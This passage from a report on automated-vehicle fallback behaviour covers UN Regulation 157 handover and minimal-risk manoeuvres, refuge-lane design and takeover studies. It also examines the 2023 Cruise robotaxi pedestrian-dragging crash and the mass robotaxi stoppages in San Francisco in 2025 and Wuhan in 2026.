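where v₁ and v₂ are the two speeds, B is the time before the other driver brakes, A is how hard that driver has to brake, and C is the gap in seconds that must remain. For an ordinary lane change, A is 3 metres per second squared and C is 1 second. For a minimal risk manoeuvre towards a slower lane or the shoulder, A is 3.7 and C is half a second. If B is 0.4 seconds in both cases, the gap falls from 96 to 71 metres.

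This makes the manoeuvre somewhat riskier in order to reach a safer place, which is the trade-off in BSI's guidance. The trade-off seems reasonable because a car that waited for a perfect gap in heavy traffic might have to stop in a live lane.

### Shoulder, refuge lane or safe harbour

Where the car stops depends on the places available along the road. *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles*, an April 2026 study by García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues, mostly at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, compared three places to stop.

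The hard shoulder is available most often, but it is the riskiest of the three because traffic passes beside it. It may also be too narrow for the car, in which case Regulation 157 lets the car stop partly on the lane marking, leaving part of it close to or in the traffic lane. In England, some motorways open the shoulder to traffic at busy times and provide separate emergency areas, each with room for one vehicle.

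An emergency refuge lane is a row of parking slots beyond the shoulder. The car slows to 30 km/h or less along the shoulder and pulls into a free slot, where the width of the shoulder separates it from the traffic.

A safe harbour is a small car park on unused land at a motorway junction, away from the main carriageway and probably behind a barrier. It is the safest of the three, but the car has to reach the next junction to use it.

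García and colleagues tested how long the slots in a refuge lane should be by having three drivers pull in past a parked car in their own vehicles. Each driver made ten attempts at each of three speeds, 10, 20 and 30 km/h, for 90 in total. They measured the gap to the parked car and adjusted it for how well the driver had centred the vehicle. The average slot needed was about 10 metres at 10 km/h and nearly 13 metres at 30 km/h, so they recommend slots of at least 13 metres.

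Human drivers made these attempts in working cars. A car with failed sensors may need more room, as the researchers acknowledge, and a tow truck needs space too. A 13-metre slot is barely longer than the BMW needed on average at 30 km/h, so many attempts probably needed a longer one.

The researchers designed the safe harbour on paper, using existing guidelines for car parks. They recommend parking angles of 60 to 70 degrees. At 60 degrees, a space 2.5 metres wide takes up 2.9 metres along the aisle, so about 34 cars fit along 100 metres of one side, compared with 7 in a refuge lane. However, parking at this angle means that a departing car's rear radar can't detect approaching traffic until the car has backed out about 1.25 metres.

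Capacity matters most in bad weather. If snow or fog becomes too heavy for automated cars to handle, many may need to stop on the same stretch of road within minutes. García and colleagues expect these cars to move onto the shoulder and drive slowly along it until they find a free slot. At 30 km/h, a car takes 4 minutes to reach a slot 2 km away, and it drives with reduced abilities the whole way, so a distant safe harbour can be a worse choice than the shoulder.

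The study didn't measure crash risk for any of the three, so its results can't show how far apart the refuges should be. Its recommendations also suit Level 4 cars better than Level 3 cars, because a Level 3 car may not be able to search for a slot, and one that can already does much of what Level 4 requires.

### Switching the system back on

Once the car has stopped, the system switches itself off. The hazard lights stay on until someone turns them off, and the car stays where it is until someone drives it away. The driver can't use the system again until they have switched the car off and on, which the regulation calls a new "engine start/run cycle". During this controlled lockout, the car can still be driven by hand.

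On a literal reading, the lockout also applies to a driver who takes over during the manoeuvre, which gives drivers a reason to respond promptly. If the car begins to brake after 10 seconds, a driver who responds after 9 seconds can switch the system back on straight away, but one who responds after 12 has to pull over and restart the car first.

After a restart, the system must still pass a self-check, find no failure that affects safety, and confirm that the driver is belted and available before it can take control again. These conditions cover the first requirement for resuming, that the problem has gone, reasonably well if the problem was in the car, but less well if it was the driver. Someone who slept through a transition demand can restart the car, drive off the shoulder and hand control back to the system within a minute, as long as they look awake. A factory usually has a supervisor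 who can ask why the robot stopped, but in the car the driver who failed to respond also authorises the restart.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a record of amendments to the regulation, lists a supplement adopted in June 2025 that revised the terminology for the system's status after a start/run cycle. An earlier British proposal sought to clarify when the system may be reinstated automatically at the start of a cycle. The wording matters because drivers need to know whether a brief stop at a service station ends the lockout.

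### How quickly people take over

Researchers have mostly studied takeovers in driving simulators. The simplest measure is how long drivers take to put their hands on the wheel, start steering or start braking. But drivers can do any of these long before they have good control of the car.

In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane after the automation switched off. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 1.3 km in 35 seconds. The drivers steered less steadily during this period than they did later, though they weren't out of control throughout.

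Response times also vary a lot between people. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to respond to requests to take over at motorway speed. In a car that follows the minimum times in Regulation 157, the slowest response would have come more than 6 seconds after the car had stopped. This comparison is a little unfair to the driver, because nothing in the experiment was urgent and the warnings didn't have to escalate as they do under the regulation.

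In 2013, Christian Gold and colleagues in Munich gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds' warning to take over before an obstacle. Those with less time reacted sooner but generally took over less well. A driver's response time is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the driver did next.

In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer to resume control when they were holding a device, such as a phone, or doing something that required looking away from the road. Drivers who had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment were faster. Simulator studies may therefore underestimate takeover times on real roads, where drivers whose cars rarely request a takeover get little practice. Regulation 157 requires the car to switch off a film on its own screen, but the car can't switch off one on a phone in the driver's hand.

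In a 2016 simulator study, Moritz Körber and colleagues compared 36 drivers aged 60 or over with 36 aged 28 or under. The older drivers reacted just as quickly but braked more often and harder. Older people who volunteer for simulator studies may well be fitter than others their age.

Sleep is probably the hardest problem. People are often groggy for several minutes after waking, and sometimes for half an hour. A driver who wakes up during a transition demand may have their eyes open and their hands on the wheel within 10 seconds, and could easily pass the attentiveness check, but still make poor decisions.

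### Can the driver be a fallback?

Critics of Level 3 argue that it encourages drivers to stop paying attention, then depends on them to regain it within seconds. The better the system works, the less often drivers have to take over, and the less prepared they will be. These critics say that a drowsy or absorbed person can't be a dependable fallback, and that calling the driver one mainly shifts blame onto the driver.

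Defenders reply that the design doesn't depend on the driver responding. The car signals the driver to take over, waits for a fixed time and then stops by itself with its hazard lights on, even if the driver sleeps through everything. This is a good argument against the simplest version of the criticism, but it applies to Regulation 157 more than to Level 3 in general, because SAE's definition doesn't require a Level 3 car to have an automatic stop. Karakaya notes that Japan also requires one, for example in Honda's Traffic Jam Pilot.

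However, a driver who responds badly can be more dangerous than one who doesn't respond. As a made-up example, suppose that drivers ignore 1 in 10 transition demands, and that 1 in 1,000 automatic stops and 1 in 1,000 takeovers end in a crash. Out of 100,000 demands, the car stops by itself 10,000 times and crashes 10 times, while drivers take over 90,000 times and crash 90 times. Making the automatic stop perfect would prevent only 10 of these 100 crashes.

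Karakaya studied how drivers interfere with the stop. In the first of four studies, people watched videos of minimal risk manoeuvres and rated them. The second tested whether blocking drivers' interventions reduces the risk of collision, and the third tested a head-up display that helps drivers decide what to do. The fourth examined the manoeuvre from the viewpoint of drivers in the surrounding traffic.

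Across the studies, drivers often preferred a different manoeuvre from the one the car performed, and this was the main reason they intervened. A driver who looks up to find the car braking in the middle lane may well try to steer for the shoulder without checking for traffic beside them. Karakaya found that giving drivers information about traffic in the neighbouring lanes could reduce this risk.

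Another option is to lock the driver out for a few seconds. SAE's scale allows designers of Level 4 cars to do this to reduce the risk of a crash. Regulation 157 lets the car weaken or suppress the driver's input when it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision, but otherwise the driver can override the car. Blocking more inputs would prevent some bad takeovers, but it would also block a driver who has seen something the car hasn't detected. The car may be carrying out the manoeuvre because its sensors have failed.

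The disagreement therefore depends largely on how good the automatic stop is. A car that can reliably reach the shoulder even after its own failures hardly needs the driver for safety and is close to Level 4. If the car can only stop in its lane after a serious failure, it still needs the driver for safety when one happens. The critics seem right about those failures, and the defenders seem right about the much more common cases in which the car is working properly and has reached the end of the stretch of road it can handle.

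### Level 3 cars on the road

Few manufacturers have offered Level 3 cars. Honda was first in 2021, when it leased out 100 Legend saloons with Traffic Jam Pilot in Japan. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed with the 7 Series in 2024. Both systems were initially limited to 60 km/h. By early 2025, Mercedes-Benz had raised its limit to 95 km/h, but only in the right-hand lane and behind another vehicle. In December 2025, China approved two models, from Changan and Arcfox, for use on certain roads in Chongqing and Beijing.

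These limits are well below the 130 km/h that Regulation 157 allows. A car that drives on for 10 seconds at 95 km/h and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared travels 351 metres before it stops, compared with 524 metres from 130 km/h. The car ahead also helps, because it shows that the lane is clear.

Approval under the regulation may not determine a car's legal status. In Great Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes both the approval of these systems and a national list of vehicles that count as self-driving.

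### The new UN regulation

The UN regulation on automated driving systems that governments adopted in June 2026 covers much more than lane keeping on motorways. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) shows that it applies to cars, vans, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives its effective date as January 2027, which fits the six-month period for objections.

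Regulation 157 specifies many of the numbers, such as 4 seconds to escalate, 10 seconds to wait and 4 metres per second squared to brake. According to the session reports that GlobalAutoRegs collects, the new regulation relies less on strict tests with pass marks and more on how the manufacturer manages safety, a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough), and monitoring of the vehicles once they are in use.

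A fixed handover time is easy to check but doesn't suit every situation equally well. Ten seconds may be generous for an alert driver in a traffic jam and far too short for someone who has just woken up. Under a safety case, a manufacturer could choose a longer time and justify it with its own data. It could also argue for a shorter one, and the authority would then need enough expertise to judge the argument. Monitoring should help the authority do so if manufacturers report how often drivers ignore transition demands and what happens afterwards.

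The new rules also cover vehicles that have nobody to hand control to. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security software company AUTOCRYPT, describes two kinds of feature in the parallel global technical regulation, which is also meant to work with certification systems other than UN type approval. The first kind needs a "fallback user" and must check that this person is ready before transferring control. If the fallback user doesn't respond, the vehicle goes to a mitigated risk condition by itself. The second kind works without a fallback user, as in a robotaxi, where any human help comes from remote staff.

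Regulation 157 will stay in force alongside the new one. Under a proposed amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), Regulation 157 would no longer apply to a lane keeping system approved under the new regulation. Manufacturers could then choose between Regulation 157's fixed requirements and the new regulation's safety case for the same kind of car. Regulators are still revising Regulation 157 and plan to vote in March 2027 on requirements for systems that drivers can activate in more than one territory, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

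China is drafting more detailed rules of its own. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the industry ministry is basing these mandatory standards for Level 3 and Level 4 on the global regulation. They will strengthen requirements for training and informing users, to help prevent misuse. Training could give drivers some practice at taking over, which they rarely get on the road, but it would do little to help a sleeping driver respond.

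## The Cruise robotaxi that stopped and then moved again, October 2023

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so after a crash its software has to decide whether to stay put or drive to a safer place. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, moved when it should have stayed put in central San Francisco. A car with a human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

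Most of the evidence comes from Cruise. Cruise (2024) released a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which had access to the car's recordings and Cruise's engineers. However, Stanford CIS (2024), a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that the published annex is heavily redacted and that Exponent has a reputation for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the two documents into one timeline and advises readers to assume that both show Cruise in the best possible light.

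### From the crossing to the final stop

The robotaxi, a converted Chevrolet Bolt with no passengers, was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, nearest the kerb, next to a Nissan Sentra. When the light turned green, both cars accelerated towards a pedestrian crossing on the far side of the junction. The times below count from the moment the robotaxi touched the pedestrian.

| Time | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
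|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | She steps onto the crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal | 9 km/h |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 22 km/h |
| −4.7 s | She pauses in the Nissan's lane, facing oncoming traffic | 24 km/h |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking | 28 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 30 km/h |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering | 31 km/h |
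| 0 s | The front bumper hits her | 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over | rising to 12 km/h |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels triggers a second stop | slowing |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest with a rear tyre on her leg | 0 |

The first stop lasted a twentieth of a second, and the dragging lasted about seven seconds.

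Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her completely by commanding the brakes 0.78 seconds before contact. She landed in the lane at that moment, so the robotaxi would have had no time to detect her first. Human drivers take at least 1.1 seconds on average to respond even to a hazard they expect, and Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too.

Koopman argues that the danger was apparent earlier. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way. At the speeds in the table, the robotaxi was about 23 metres from the point of contact when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. If it had taken a full second to react and then braked at a moderate 3 metres per second squared, it would have stopped about 5 metres short of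 that point. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in Exponent's summary that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her.

### Why it moved again

After a collision, a subsystem of Cruise's software estimated what the car had hit, on which side and how severely, and then chose a response. If the collision was serious, the car made an emergency stop and stayed there. If it was milder, the car made an "outermost lane stop", pulling over to the edge of the road.

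The software stopped classifying the pedestrian correctly about 0.3 seconds before impact. According to Exponent, this made no difference to what followed, because the collision subsystem treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a possible person.

The software's key error was that it located her incorrectly. Just before the impact, the lidars could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, recorded a side impact and selected the milder response.

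Even then, the car didn't need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and drove on to find another. Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. On this account, the pedestrian would probably not have been dragged if either estimate had been right. Designers should expect both blind spots near the bumper and mistakes in maps.

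Nothing in the system then checked whether the way was clear. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left-side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The car stopped only because her body obstructed it. The traction control reacted at 3.8 seconds, and two seconds later the difference in rotation between the wheels put the car into a "degraded state", Cruise's term for reduced driving ability after a fault.

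Exponent says this caused an immediate stop, but the car took another three seconds to come to rest. Even moderate braking from 12 km/h would have stopped it in just over a second. Koopman notes that Cruise's own definition of the state involves slowing gradually. Without the wheel mismatch, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) to find a place to stop.

### Why clearing the lane is usually right

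Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the notice it filed with NHTSA, says its cars pulled out of traffic after many collisions to limit risk and disruption. Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes. If a robotaxi has scraped a parked van, staying in the lane protects nobody, exposes passengers and following drivers to a second crash, and can block an ambulance. Cruise's cars had already obstructed traffic and emergency crews in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that criticism of these incidents may have pushed its designers to make the cars move out of the way quickly.

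But a human driver who has felt a bump can get out and look. To follow the same rule safely, software has to determine what the car hit and, if it might have been a person, where that person is now. It also has to check that nothing is obstructing the wheels or lying under the car, and that the new stopping place is better than the current one. Cruise's software located both the person and the edge of the lane incorrectly, and it didn't check under the car before moving again.

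Failing to detect a person is weak evidence that the way is clear, because the sensors can't see under the car. As a made-up example, suppose that 1 in 10 people hit at this speed end up underneath. Suppose also that the sensors detect 95% of those who end up elsewhere and none of those underneath. If the sensors detect nobody after the impact, the probability that the person is under the car is

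0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 69%

So losing track of someone the car has just hit should make the software much less willing to move.

### Comparing the two errors

The car can stay when it should move, in which case it blocks the lane and somebody may run into it. Or it can move when it should stay, and drag or crush a person. Let p be the probability that someone is under the car or caught on it, D the extra harm that moving would do to that person, and W the expected harm from waiting in the lane until somebody has checked. Ignoring the ordinary risks of pulling over, moving at once is better only if

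p × D < W

Suppose that waiting for a minute on a city street has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious injury, and that moving with a person underneath almost always causes one. The car should then move at once only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 100,000. The chance may well be that low after the car scrapes a parked van on an empty street, but it can't be after the car has run over something that might be a person. On a motorway, waiting might be 100 times as dangerous, which would raise the threshold to 1 in 1,000, still far too low to justify moving after hitting a possible pedestrian.

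Finding the real values takes data, such as crash records of how often vehicles run into stopped cars on different kinds of road and how often people end up underneath after different kinds of impact. Designers' intuitions about what is plausible are a poor substitute. According to Koopman, Cruise staff discussing whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian used phrases like "insane hypothetical", and the chief executive called the crash an "edge case". Even an extremely rare event can decide the comparison if D is large enough.

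Koopman proposes that a car shouldn't attempt to move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath. This seems right as a default after any collision with a possible person. The Cruise software already classified the object it had hit as a possible person, so a rule to stay put after such a collision would have kept the car still without better sensors, regardless of which side it registered the impact on.

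There are exceptions, such as a car stopped on a railway crossing with a train coming. Staying also carries some risk for a trapped person, because another vehicle could push the car over them. But these dangers are reasons to get help and warn traffic quickly, and they rarely justify driving off without checking.

### The minimal risk event

The British concept of a minimal risk event helps explain what was wrong with the pull-over. In a 2022 project, the innovation centre Connected Places Catapult used "MRX" to mean a minimal risk manoeuvre together with the stopped state it leads to. BSI's definition also includes the trigger.

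Ranking stopping places by risk can be misleading if nothing else is considered. García and colleagues, drawing on BSI's work, rank designated parking areas as low risk, followed by lay-bys, hard shoulders, soft shoulders, side roads, and bus or cycle lanes. Stopping where the vehicle completely blocks a traffic lane is at the high-risk end. Weather, traffic, passengers and cargo can change the risk of a particular place. Based on this ranking alone, a car that has stopped in its lane should nearly always move if it can.

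Including the risk of the manoeuvre, M in the earlier formula, changes the answer. The Cruise car was already in the outermost lane, next to a cycle lane marked off by flexible posts. Even if the road had been clear, moving another 6 metres, or 30, would have done little to reduce r, the risk per minute of standing in the road. With a person under the car, M was enormous.

The trigger matters because it affects how likely the car's path is to be clear. After a minor sensor fault, the space just in front of the wheels is probably as empty as it was a second earlier, but after a collision it may contain the person the car has just hit. The same pull-over, on the same road and to the same destination, can therefore have a very different M.

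Connected Places Catapult's project covered cars that suffer a system failure or leave the conditions they were designed for, but not wrong actions by a system that is otherwise working normally. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the Cruise crash. The collision response ran as designed but relied on a wrong estimate of where the person was. A framework for choosing the best fallback can't prevent this unless it accounts for cases where the car has misidentified what triggered the fallback.

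### What remote staff could have done

Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona could see and hear through the car but weren't driving it. They connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Before a meeting with NHTSA the next day, a Cruise manager planned to say that the car pulled over because remote assistance had described the crash as a minor collision. The timings rule this out, since the car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Cruise later told California's regulators that the car had made the decision on its own.

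The connection was fast enough that a short wait could have helped. Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote staff is justified after a collision, even under public pressure to keep traffic moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that waiting for remote confirmation or keeping a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging. If the connection fails, the car should presumably stay where it is with its hazard lights on.

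Remote confirmation works only if staff get the right pictures and act on them. The first clip the car sent lasted three seconds and showed only the collision. A 14-second clip that arrived about three minutes later also left out the dragging. The left-side camera would have been the most useful, because it showed the pedestrian's legs.

The people involved also have to pass on what they see. One remote operator later described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Cruise still classified the crash as minor at first, and upgraded it only after two hours. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, although a bystander called them within about two minutes.

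Emergency crews reached the car eight minutes after the crash and, speaking through it, told the remote staff several times to disable it and make sure it didn't move. The crews were best placed to judge the danger, but this lockout came long after the car had done the damage. Until then, the degraded state had probably kept the car in place, because Cruise's faults of this kind latch and a field team has to collect the vehicle.

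### The recall and later guidance

On 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix to help the cars detect people underneath them or outside the area immediately around them. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided the data didn't justify grounding the cars. The fleet kept driving with the same collision response while Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to see whether the problem could recur. Cruise paused all driverless operations on 26 October.

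Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), dated 2 November, covered 950 units of its driving software. The remedy was an update to the collision subsystem. Cruise said the car would have remained stationary on 2 October if it had had this update. The company installed it first on test cars with safety drivers, and promised to install it on the driverless cars before they returned to service. According to NHTSA's summary, the reason for the recall was that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

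The recall notice doesn't describe how the updated software chooses between staying and moving. If Cruise only improved the estimate of where the impact occurred, the update would fix the error in this crash but might fail when a different estimate is wrong. Making the car stay put whenever it may have hit a person would cover many more cases, but it would also block more lanes.

BSI's March 2025 guide supports a more careful choice by making the trigger part of the decision, which gives designers a reason to treat a collision differently from a sensor fault. BSI also added material on how to communicate incidents, a weak point in Cruise's response. But the guide is voluntary, so it doesn't oblige anyone to keep a car still after it hits a person.

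García and colleagues (2026) say that a stopped car should keep reassessing its position and may need to move somewhere safer, for example if the weather gets worse. That is reasonable in a storm, but after a collision each new movement carries the same danger as the first, so the car would need to check underneath itself before every move.

NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permit for driverless cars, saying that Cruise had not disclosed the second movement. Quinn Emanuel concluded that staff had tried to show regulators the full video over a poor internet connection but had never pointed out the dragging, although more than 100 employees had been told about it. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according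 to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

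## Robotaxi fleets that stopped in traffic: San Francisco 2025 and Wuhan 2026

In San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026, large numbers of robotaxis stopped in traffic at the same time and didn't get out of the way. This was the opposite of the Cruise failure, in which a robotaxi moved when it should have stayed put.

A single robotaxi stopped in a lane mainly endangers its passengers and the traffic behind it. When a hundred stop, they also block one another, the staff who come to move them, and ambulances. A designer who checks the safety of one car at a time can miss these blockages.

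### The blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Hundreds of robotaxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, were working in the area.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and then take turns. Sometimes it also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits at the junction for the answer. The company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, and they had worked in smaller outages. The checks produce only a few extra requests when a few signals are dark, but a blackout across a third of a city gives hundreds of cars a reason to send one.

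Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a January 2026 filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services. The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars operated adequately for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and began parking the cars or calling them back to its depots.

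Waymo could have suspended the service earlier. At a hearing in March 2026, its staff told the city's supervisors that they had wanted passengers to finish their trips, and that the electricity company had estimated too optimistically when power would return, The Voice of San Francisco reports.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and had 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area. The commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these events, the car then drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to go and move it. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63 of these retrievals, which fits the remaining 4%.

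There were 1,593 stops, or nearly two for each car, although SFCTA's summary mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says that some of the stops were due to ordinary traffic jams, and that some of the cars its staff retrieved had parked out of the way.

The most useful figure would be how long the stoppages lasted, because a car that blocked a junction for two minutes and one that blocked a junction for two hours each count as one stoppage. The commission asked for it, and the supervisors asked again in March, but Waymo has not given it to them.

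### Who answers when a car needs help

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars. The agents answer requests from a shared pool rather than watching particular cars, and return to the pool after each request. Requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

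Most of what the public knows about remote assistance comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey. In February 2026 he sent questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Without that number, nobody outside the companies can work out how many staff a fleet needs.

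The companies told Markey that their vehicles don't depend on an agent's answer to stay safe. If nobody responds to one of Aurora's driverless lorries, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo told Markey that the average time between a request and the advice is "a matter of seconds". The car keeps driving itself in the meantime and usually resolves the question before an agent answers. If the connection fails, the car can carry on until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

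This seems to leave a gap, because many cars in the blackout still had a connection but weren't getting an answer. Waymo's filing describes them as waiting at the junction until an agent dealt with their request, and doesn't mention a time limit after which they would pull over.

The report from Markey's office focuses heavily on latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the agent. Average one-way latency ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. Waymo's average was 150 milliseconds for agents in the US and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half of its agents work. Latency matters a great deal for remote driving, which Tesla allows at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). It matters much less for a car stopped at a junction, where an extra tenth of a second adds little to a wait of several minutes for an agent. None of the report's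 five main findings covers what happens when too many cars need help at once.

The report is more convincing about the risk of bad advice from remote assistants. All seven companies claimed their vehicles would ignore dangerous suggestions, but the NTSB found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Rushing assistants through a backlog of requests would presumably make such mistakes more common.

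In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate the companies, Markey (2026) accepts that remote assistance may be an important safeguard.

### How a backlog builds

Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they clear 140 requests a minute. Cars hardly wait if 120 requests arrive each minute, but if 200 arrive, the backlog grows by 60 a minute and reaches 600 after ten minutes. A new request then waits for 600 others, which takes 600 / 140 = 4.3 minutes.

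| Requests per minute | Backlog after 10 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | about 0 | a few seconds at most |
| 160 | 200 | 1.4 minutes |
| 200 | 600 | 4.3 minutes |
| 300 | 1,600 | 11.4 minutes |

The service can therefore look fine until shortly before it fails. An operator who sees the agents working at 85% of capacity, with almost no delay, may not realise that a one-third rise in requests will leave hundreds of cars stopped in the road.

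The backlog also outlasts the surge. If requests fall from 200 to 100 a minute, the agents reduce the backlog of 600 by only 40 a minute, so clearing it takes another 15 minutes. A car that is already waiting may not send more requests, which would limit the backlog, but only once much of the fleet has stopped.

The real numbers in San Francisco must have been different. Even if the cars had made 7,000 crossings in one hour and requested confirmation for every one, they would have sent only 117 requests a minute, which the 70 agents in the example could handle. So the answers probably took much longer than 30 seconds, or far fewer than 70 people were available, or the cars were also sending many requests about other things, such as the gridlock. The second explanation is plausible because Waymo's agents serve several cities and can only answer the kinds of request they are certified for.

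Poor management of the queue can make the delay worse. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, raised this possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* soon after the blackout. He points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. If ten cars are stuck behind one, an agent may free all of them by answering the front car first, but a system that treats every car separately has no basis for giving that car priority. The stuck cars may also add to the load by sending new requests about the obstruction in front of them.

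### What Waymo changed

The most important change was making the cars send fewer requests. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars cross dark junctions there without a confirmation check. At the March hearing, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

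In the example, cutting requests from 200 to 140 a minute helps as much as hiring 30 more agents. It also works immediately, whereas a company can't train extra staff during a blackout. But nobody then checks the car's judgement at a junction where it would previously have requested help. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars can mostly manage, but Waymo hasn't said how many of those crossings an agent had confirmed.

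Waymo has also set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which should let it act before a backlog builds. It told the supervisors that it had introduced a way to prioritize urgent problems and given its emergency hotline staff more training. It wouldn't say how many remote staff it has per car or when it would add capacity.

These changes suit another blackout like this one. An earthquake might also damage roads and bring down the mobile network, and cars would then need help with problems that a blackout setting doesn't solve. Smith and Matt Wansley have called for planning with local officials for lost communications and for more work than remote assistants and retrieval crews can handle.

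### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, had more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan. On the evening of 31 March, at least 100 of them stopped in the road and couldn't move. Police said that nobody was injured and that passengers could get out safely, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. But some passengers were afraid to open the door because of passing traffic, and called the police instead.

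*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang Zhen, 2026) describes the experience of one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated stretch of the city's Third Ring Road. Nobody answered his calls to customer service, and the app still showed the trip as under way. After about 30 minutes, the car played a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded. The trip took almost two hours instead of the usual 20 minutes.

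Online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis. The Chinese news site ifeng, in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), also mentions several rear-end collisions, which it attributes to drivers who couldn't avoid the stopped cars in time. None of these reports gives an exact number of collisions.

Police blamed the Wuhan stoppage on a "system failure", and by late July neither Baidu nor the government had published any details, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a breakdown in communication with Baidu's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. Ifeng states that the cars lost contact with the cloud, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were. This would explain why so many stopped together, but ifeng cites no evidence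 for it.

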